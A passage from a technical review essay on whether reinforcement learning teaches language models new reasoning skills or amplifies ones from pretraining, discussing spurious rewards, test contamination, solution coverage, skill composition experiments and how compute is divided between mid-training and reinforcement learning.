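| TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct2 | 33.4% | 43.6% |
| All three | 33.4% | 43.8% |

Adding OpenMathInstruct2 to TinyGSM in pretraining raised the score by 29 points when measured before reinforcement learning and by 34 when measured after it. Reinforcement learning itself added 4 to 10 points. The gain from OpenMathInstruct2 was larger partly because it includes problems modelled on MATH, which made it close to the test. Even so, reinforcement learning helped most where pretraining had already supplied relevant solutions. Single-attempt scores on recent AIME problems barely changed.

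### Random rewards and contaminated tests

If reinforcement learning mostly amplifies what is already in a model, it might sometimes help even when the rewards carry no information. Shao and colleagues reported such a case in *Spurious Rewards* (2025). According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of work on faulty rewards, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse, and the Qwen gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025.

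Random rewards should cancel out, since they raise an answer's probability as often as they lower it. Shao's explanation for why they don't involves clipping, a rule in the training algorithm that limits how far each update can change a token's probability. If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 90% can't reach it by rising, because that would take it to 108%, so the rule only limits how far it can fall. A token with a probability of 1% hits the limit at 1.2%. On balance, this favors tokens that were already likely. In Qwen2.5-Math, it would strengthen the model's existing tendency to reason by writing code.

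*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) offers a simpler explanation, that Qwen's training data included the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a benchmark that was not in the training data, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Under this account, random rewards helped Qwen recall memorised answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) claims to locate the layers responsible for this recall, but it treats every question the model got right only after reinforcement learning as leaked, which assumes much of what the paper sets out to explain.

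The dispute has since spread to other models. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that spurious rewards also improved a Llama model's performance on two tasks. That model almost never reasoned in code, so the tendency to write code can't fully explain the effect. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how varied a model's answers are. The paper's training data did not overlap with Qwen's listed sources, but the test questions could still have been contaminated.

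*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, one from pretraining and one from mid-training, on the same stored answers with the same random rewards, and got different results. Which answers happened to be rewarded can't explain the difference, so it must come from something in the checkpoints' earlier training.

Karan and Du's results suggest that much of the gain from random rewards may not require memorisation. Lowering the sampling temperature, with no training, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH500 by 19.4 points, nearly as much as random rewards did. Random rewards may simply have made the model sample its likely answers more often. This could also help it recall memorised solutions, so the two explanations are compatible. Either way, a gain for Qwen on MATH500 is weak evidence that a new training method teaches reasoning.

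### Why coverage predicts better than loss

Reinforcement learning needs occasional successes to amplify. GRPO, the usual algorithm for this kind of training, samples a group of answers to each problem and gives answer *i* the weight

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward, 1 if correct and 0 if not. If every answer in the group is wrong, every reward equals the mean and there is nothing to learn. With eight answers and a success rate of 2%, 15% of groups contain at least one correct answer. At a success rate of one in a million, fewer than one group in 100,000 does.

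So what matters is coverage, the probability that the base model gives to complete correct solutions. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) argues mathematically that good coverage is both necessary and sufficient for post-training to succeed, and for the simpler method of sampling many answers and keeping the best. Loss is a less reliable guide because it is an average. An example with invented numbers shows how it can mislead, assuming each problem has one correct solution:

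| Model | Chance of the correct solution | Average loss on the solutions | Success on one attempt | Solved within 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% on every problem | 4.6 | 1% | 99% |
| B | 50% on four-fifths of problems, one in a million on the rest | 3.3 | 40% | 80% |

Model B has the lower loss and a far better score, but on a fifth of the problems it gives almost no correct answers for reinforcement learning to reinforce. Model A starts with a much lower score but could end up with a higher one after reinforcement learning. This may be why base-model scores did not predict the results of reinforcement learning in Wang's mid-training experiments.

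The theory also explains how training a model to predict the next token improves coverage, even though coverage is not the training objective. According to the paper, coverage on new problems improves faster than loss does. Loss can stay high because of features such as the length of the text, even when coverage is already good enough for post-training. The paper therefore proposes ways to choose between checkpoints by coverage instead of loss. For a real model, though, measuring coverage on hard problems takes many samples, because a success rate of one in a million is hard to tell from zero.

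### Facts are harder to add

Coverage is especially poor for facts missing from the pretraining text. If that text never included a person's date of birth, a model guessing at random within the right century has about a 1 in 36,500 chance of being right. With eight attempts per group, reinforcement learning would reward a correct guess in about one of every 4,600 groups.

Even a perfect learner could learn few facts from rewards. Morris and colleagues point out that a right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit of information. They trained on GSM8K by sampling four answers to each of 7,500 problems in each of three passes, so the rewards contained at most 90,000 bits, or about 11 kilobytes. Allen-Zhu and Li's imaginary biographies contain roughly 50 bits per person, so 90,000 bits would be enough to encode about 1,800 of them.

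Supervised fine-tuning can give the model the right answer directly, but it seems a poor way to add many facts. Allen-Zhu and Li's models needed many exposures to learn facts, and O'Brien's filtered models relearned biology slowly.

Fine-tuning may damage existing knowledge. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* describes the fine-tuned Mistral model denying that Facebook had changed its name, which the researchers take as a sign that it had lost information that the base model had. A developer who needs a model to use new facts will probably do better to put them in the pretraining text, in varied wording, or supply them in the prompt.

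## When reinforcement learning builds new skills from old ones

Reinforcement learning can't teach a fact that the model never guesses, but a method for solving a long problem may consist entirely of steps the model already knows, called primitive skills. If a model can do each step but never combines them correctly until reinforcement learning rewards it for doing so, it's reasonable to say the training built a new skill. To check this, researchers need to know exactly what the model could do beforehand. They can't know that for a model trained on a web crawl, so most of the evidence comes from artificial tasks.

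### Learning to combine functions

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) wrote 25 small functions that change a string of characters. For example, one puts brackets around every character, and another removes consecutive repeats. The functions had meaningless names such as func_16, so the model couldn't have inferred what they did from the names or learned it in pretraining.

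The researchers first taught Llama 3.1 8B Instruct the single functions. They gave the model each function's code, had it work out the output for various strings, and kept the correct solutions. They then removed the code from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on the prompts and solutions, so that it had to memorise what each function does. In the next stage, the prompts contained only the functions' names, and reinforcement learning rewarded correct outputs. None of the functions in the test problems appeared in this stage.

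The result depended on whether the reinforcement learning included combinations of functions. After training on single functions, the model solved about 90% of single-function problems but under 25% of those with two functions and almost none with three or more. After training on pairs, it solved about 30% of problems with three functions and 15% of those with four, although it had not trained on either.

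Combining functions must be a separate skill from getting each one right. If it weren't, a model with 90% accuracy per function would solve 73% of three-function problems (0.9³), but the model trained on single functions solved almost none. After training on pairs, the model ignored or misread the nesting much less often, and 55% of its remaining failures came from getting a single function wrong.

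The skill also carried over to Countdown, the number game from Gandhi's experiments. A model that had learned the basic steps of Countdown and then practised combinations only on strings solved 35% of Countdown problems at the third level of difficulty. By contrast, fine-tuning on correct solutions to the same pairs of string functions improved accuracy on combinations of three functions by less than one percentage point.

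Yuan and colleagues suspect that base models caught up with trained ones in Yue's experiments partly because the tests left little new to learn. On the string task, reinforcement learning raised pass@k substantially from near zero for hard combinations, but only made success more frequent on easy ones.

It is less clear how new the skill was. Llama must have been trained on a lot of code with nested functions, so reinforcement learning may have elicited a general ability to combine functions and applied it to unfamiliar ones. The paper also gives the starting accuracy on three-function problems as near zero in one place and 5% in another. If it was 5% on every problem, 128 attempts at each would solve nearly all of them, so the skill would count as latent.

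### Knowing the parts is often not enough

Other experiments also found that practising skills separately doesn't teach a model to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often scored above 69% on single mathematical skills after reinforcement learning, but in almost all cases they failed on problems that needed two of those skills together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds that training on combined tasks also improves the single skills, while training on single skills may not be enough for the combined tasks. *Composition-RL* (2026) reports that, for models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, training on combined problems works better than training on the original ones.

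Researchers disagree more about whether rewards alone can teach a model to combine skills. *Select and Improve* (2026) used chains of small algebra problems, where each answer feeds into the next. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems worked well if supervised fine-tuning had included chains of two. Without those examples it achieved nothing, even though the model could solve each part. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) had a similar result with four nested string functions. Reinforcement learning alone stayed below 3% accuracy. Supervised examples of combinations raised accuracy to about 40%, and reinforcement learning with half the token budget then raised it to about 50%.

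These results may conflict less than they seem to. Yuan's team began with pairs, which the model sometimes solved. The other two teams began with longer chains, which an untrained model would almost never get right, so there was almost nothing to reward.

### Two measurements to make before training

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, tested this explanation directly. Qu proposes measuring two things in a base model before applying reinforcement learning. Full-solution support is whether complete correct solutions appear within a practical number of attempts, which is close to coverage. Atomic primitive coverage is whether the model can carry out each step when the prompt supplies the starting point and names the operation. It is the success rate on the least reliable step:

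$$\hat{c}(x) = \min_j q_j(x)$$

where $q_j(x)$ is the chance of getting step *j* of problem *x* right. The two measurements give three regimes:

| Regime | Single steps | Complete solutions | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | Reliable | Appear in samples | Reinforcement learning |
| Composition-limited | Reliable | Almost never appear | Worked examples of combinations, easier problems first, or rewards for partial progress |
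| Acquisition-limited | Unreliable | Almost never appear | Mid-training or fine-tuning on the missing steps |

If a model produces complete solutions but fails at the single steps, Qu suspects that the measurement is flawed. The model may have memorised the answers or be using a method that the tester didn't think of.

The experiment used two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying F and then G to 48213 gives 82134 and then 12134. Each problem combined two to four operations, including both F and G. Qu fine-tuned three small models in different ways, then applied the same reinforcement learning to each and tested them on 150 new problems. These are single-attempt scores before and after reinforcement learning:

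| Fine-tuning | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 100 combinations | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 300 combinations | 0.3% → 17% | 0.1% → 23% | 0.5% → 40% |
| F and G | 0% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 combinations | 6% → 45% | 55% → 98% | 5% → 31% |
| F and G, then 300 combinations | 75% → 99% | 96% → 99% | 19% → 87% |

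After fine-tuning on F and G separately, all three models performed each operation almost perfectly, but none solved a single test problem in 64 attempts at each. Reinforcement learning then did not improve the two Qwen models. With 100 worked combinations added, it helped a lot, both in how reliably the models solved problems and in how many they could solve at all. For Qwen3, the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts rose from 18% to 48%.

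Gemma improved without any worked combinations. Qu checked the training logs and found that, before reinforcement learning, Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. If it solved each of them only once, that is about one success in 21,000 attempts. At that rate, 9,600 attempts at the test problems would probably all fail, so the test would not detect this rare ability. This explanation is plausible, but the paper gives no matching count for the Qwen models.

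The results support the idea that reinforcement learning needs the model to produce complete solutions occasionally, but they don't yet show that measuring single steps improves the prediction. Models trained on F and 300 combinations improved, even though they scored about zero on G by itself. They had apparently learned G only as part of a sequence. Primitive skills did reduce the number of examples needed, since 100 combinations were enough for models that knew both operations but didn't help those that knew only F.

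This is a preprint by a single researcher, with one toy task and models of up to 1.7 billion parameters. Qu offers no principled way to set the boundaries between regimes. Fine-tuning on single operations may also have taught the models to stop after one step, which would make combining operations look harder than it would be for an ordinary base model.

### Just beyond the pretrained range

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, also controlled the pretraining by training models with 100 million parameters from scratch on 10 billion tokens of generated arithmetic word problems. Each problem has a hidden graph of quantities that depend on one another, and the problem's difficulty is the number of arithmetic operations. A program can put the same graph into different settings, such as animals in zoos or teachers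 in schools. A solution counted as correct only if every intermediate step and the answer were right, which rules out lucky guesses.

Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. Given up to 128 attempts at each problem, the resulting model solved nearly all of these, some with 11 to 14 operations, and almost none with 15 to 20. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning with about 200,000 problems from one of four difficulty ranges.

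On problems within the pretrained range, reinforcement learning raised single-attempt accuracy but never raised pass@128, the share of problems solved at least once in 128 attempts. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 by up to 42% on those problems and harder ones. Training on problems with 17 to 20 operations made little progress because the model rarely earned a reward. Training on problems the model had already mastered also taught it little.

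Zhang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning extends a model's abilities only when the training problems are at the "edge of competence", where the model usually fails but sometimes succeeds. This conclusion would reconcile Yue's results with Yuan's. They recommend choosing problems that the model fails on one attempt but solves within many, and updating the selection as the model improves.

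However, better reliability on familiar steps could produce the same pattern. Suppose a model gets each operation right 70% of the time, and reinforcement learning raises this to 90% (invented numbers):

| Success per operation | 10 operations, one attempt | 10 operations, 128 attempts | 20 operations, one attempt | 20 operations, 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.8% | 97% | 0.08% | 10% |
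| 90% | 35% | over 99.9% | 12% | over 99.9% |

Pass@128 barely changes for the short problems and rises tenfold for the long ones, although the model has learned no new operations and no new way of combining them. So pass@128 can rise because the model gets single steps right more often. Yuan's experiment is better evidence of a new skill, because high accuracy on single functions did not lead to success on combinations.

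Zhang and colleagues also compared the structures of correct solutions with those from a familiar setting. The structures differed more often when the problems were harder, and the researchers took this as a sign of new reasoning. But a correct solution has to follow the structure of its problem, so some of the difference may come from the problems.

The benefit of reinforcement learning also depended on how much hard material was in the pretraining text. Reinforcement learning helped most when 20% of the pretraining problems came from the upper end of the difficulty range. In that case, it raised pass@128 on the hardest problems by over 22 points. With more hard problems in pretraining, the base model was better and reinforcement learning added less.

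### How much text a new setting needs

In another experiment, the pretraining text contained zoo problems of every length but only the simplest school problems, with two operations. The researchers varied the share of school problems, then applied reinforcement learning to an equal mix of zoo and school problems with up to 20 operations.

Reinforcement learning failed to teach the model to solve longer school problems when school problems made up none or only 0.1% of the pretraining data, but at 1% it succeeded even on problems with 20 operations. The model could evidently extend its skill at long chains of arithmetic to the new setting, but only after learning the basics of that setting in pretraining.

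Zhang and colleagues suggest making basic skills about 1% of the pretraining data, but this figure is unlikely to apply to all corpora. In a separate test, 0.1% was enough when the school problems covered all lengths, and the skill transferred even when reinforcement learning included no school problems. But when simple school problems made up only 1% of the pretraining data, reinforcement learning needed about 10% school problems to work well.

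The threshold may also depend on the number of examples rather than their share. In a run of 10 billion tokens, 0.1% is about 10 million and 1% is about 100 million. In a run of 33 trillion tokens, 0.1% would be 33 billion. Huang's experiments with rare tasks suggest that both the share and model size matter, so a large model trained on a large corpus might need a much smaller share.

### Dividing compute between mid-training and reinforcement learning

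Mid-training can supply worked examples of the same problems that reinforcement learning would use, so Zhang and colleagues compared different ways to divide a fixed budget between them. For a network with *N* parameters, reinforcement learning takes about 2*N* operations to write each token, another 2*N* to compare it with a reference copy of the model, and 6*N* to learn from it. That is 10*N*, compared with 6*N* for ordinary training, so the cost in ordinary training tokens is

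$$T_{\text{RL}} \approx \frac{5}{3}\,n\,r\,L$$

where *n* is the number of problems, *r* the number of answers sampled for each, and *L* the length of a problem and answer. With six answers of up to 2,048 tokens, one problem costs as much as training on about 20,000 tokens of text.

Combining mid-training with reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. Using 20% of the compute budget for reinforcement learning and the rest for mid-training gave the best single-attempt accuracy on problems with 11 to 14 operations, while using 80% for reinforcement learning was best for problems with 15 to 20.

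At larger budgets, mid-training no longer had the advantage on every measure. From 8.4 billion tokens upwards, reinforcement learning alone gave the best pass@128 on the hardest problems, although the 80% split still had the best single-attempt accuracy. That budget is nearly as large as the whole pretraining run. Worked examples may mainly save the time needed to find the first successes, which matters less in a long training run.

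Rewarding correct intermediate steps, not just the final answer, also raised single-attempt accuracy on the hardest problems by 4–5%.

### Evidence from ordinary text and larger models

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a model with 1 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens of natural and synthetic text, a fifth of them high-quality mathematics. They applied reinforcement learning to checkpoints along the way. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%. From 10 billion tokens onward, it worked as well as the usual sequence of supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning.

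These gains came early in pretraining, but the model had already trained on some mathematics by then. Four billion tokens of this mixture contain about 800 million tokens of mathematics. Some runs from the earliest checkpoints failed to improve, and the reported scores exclude them.

Reinforcement learning raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when applied directly to a checkpoint, but after supervised fine-tuning it raised pass@1 and lowered pass@32. Bansal and colleagues therefore argue that supervised fine-tuning causes the narrowing that others have blamed on reinforcement learning. This can't fully explain the results from Yue's team, who found narrowing after applying reinforcement learning directly to base models. Bansal's team stopped at 32 attempts, and Yue's base models often needed tens or hundreds to catch up with the models trained by reinforcement learning, so more attempts might have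 reduced or reversed the pass@32 gain.

Supervised fine-tuning did better with more varied data, and it beat reinforcement learning on pass@8 and pass@32 when it used all of the roughly 23 available solutions per problem instead of one. Training on varied, good solutions seems to teach a model more ways to solve a problem than it finds through its own attempts.

Bansal's team also compared data directly with compute. On MATH, a harder test, reinforcement learning on the original checkpoints was less effective than supervised fine-tuning. To improve it, they tried pretraining a model four times as large on the same text and, separately, training the small model on another 10 billion tokens, mostly of mathematics and reasoning. The larger model started from a higher score but gained no more from reinforcement learning, while the small model with the extra text gained much more. By the 6*ND*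 rule, the extra text increased pretraining compute by 20%, whereas the larger model needed four times the original compute.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) makes a stronger case that reinforcement learning can teach new skills, based on programming tasks. It trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to write programs that simulate moving and rotating objects, with 1,000 problems for each of six skills. A program earned a reward only if it passed every test. The success rate jumped after about 200 steps, and the trained model solved about 60–70% of problems that combined the skills in new ways, compared with almost none before. It still solved almost no problems that involved a qualitatively new kind of motion.

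The paper suggests that simulations are easy to combine because a program can join the parts without a new line of reasoning. That would explain the difference from *OMEGA*, where problems often needed a new strategy. The starting model had also been trained extensively on undisclosed data, so outsiders can't tell whether it had already learned to combine simulations.

Results from Countdown fall between these two. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) found that what models learned through reinforcement learning carried over to games with more numbers and to expressions with new shapes. Models mastered balanced expressions such as (3 × 4) + (5 × 6) before deeply nested ones. They remained weak where most of the calculation was on the right, as in 50 − (6 × (3 + 4)). A new combination of familiar steps can therefore be harder than another with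 the same number of steps.

Supporters of the view that reinforcement learning creates new skills also cite *ProRL*, a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues of unusually long training runs. According to Zhang and colleagues, its successes include synthetic reasoning tasks that base models do badly on. Similarly, in the smaller experiments, gains beyond the base model came on tasks the base model could rarely solve.

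### Why outsiders can't divide the credit at the frontier

How much these results matter for the strongest models depends partly on how much reinforcement learning those models get. In his remark about spending, Amodei did not say what share of the total went to reinforcement learning, and Olmo 3's post-training time also includes supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning.

In Zhang and colleagues' small experiments, the main reinforcement learning runs used up to 42% as much compute as pretraining, by the researchers' own formula. To match that share after pretraining on 33 trillion tokens, a developer who samples eight 32,000-token answers per problem would need about 32 million problems, counting repeats. Yue found no new skills in far smaller runs, which is weak evidence about what a run of that size could do.

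Even an exact figure for compute would not show where a skill came from. To find out, researchers would need to sample the base model many times on the same problems and search its pretraining text for similar solutions. Closed laboratories generally allow neither, and outsiders can't search DeepSeek's pretraining text.

Synthetic data makes the separation even harder. Olmo's mid-training text included reasoning traces from OpenAI's o4-mini, a model trained to reason at length. If reinforcement learning builds a skill in one model and developers train a second model on the first model's solutions, the skill is latent in the second model before its own reinforcement learning begins. An experiment on the second model would detect only elicitation, even though the skill first came from reinforcement learning.

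Even with full access, the division of credit would depend on the method chosen, because the stages multiply each other's effects. In Qu's experiment, Qwen3 fine-tuned on both operations scored 0%. Adding 100 worked combinations raised the score to 6%, reinforcement learning without them left it at 0%, and the two together raised it to 45%. Reinforcement learning therefore contributed 39 points if counted after the examples and none if counted before them. Averaging over both orders, as in the Shapley calculation for corpora and recipes, gives about 19 points to reinforcement learning and 26 to the 100 examples.
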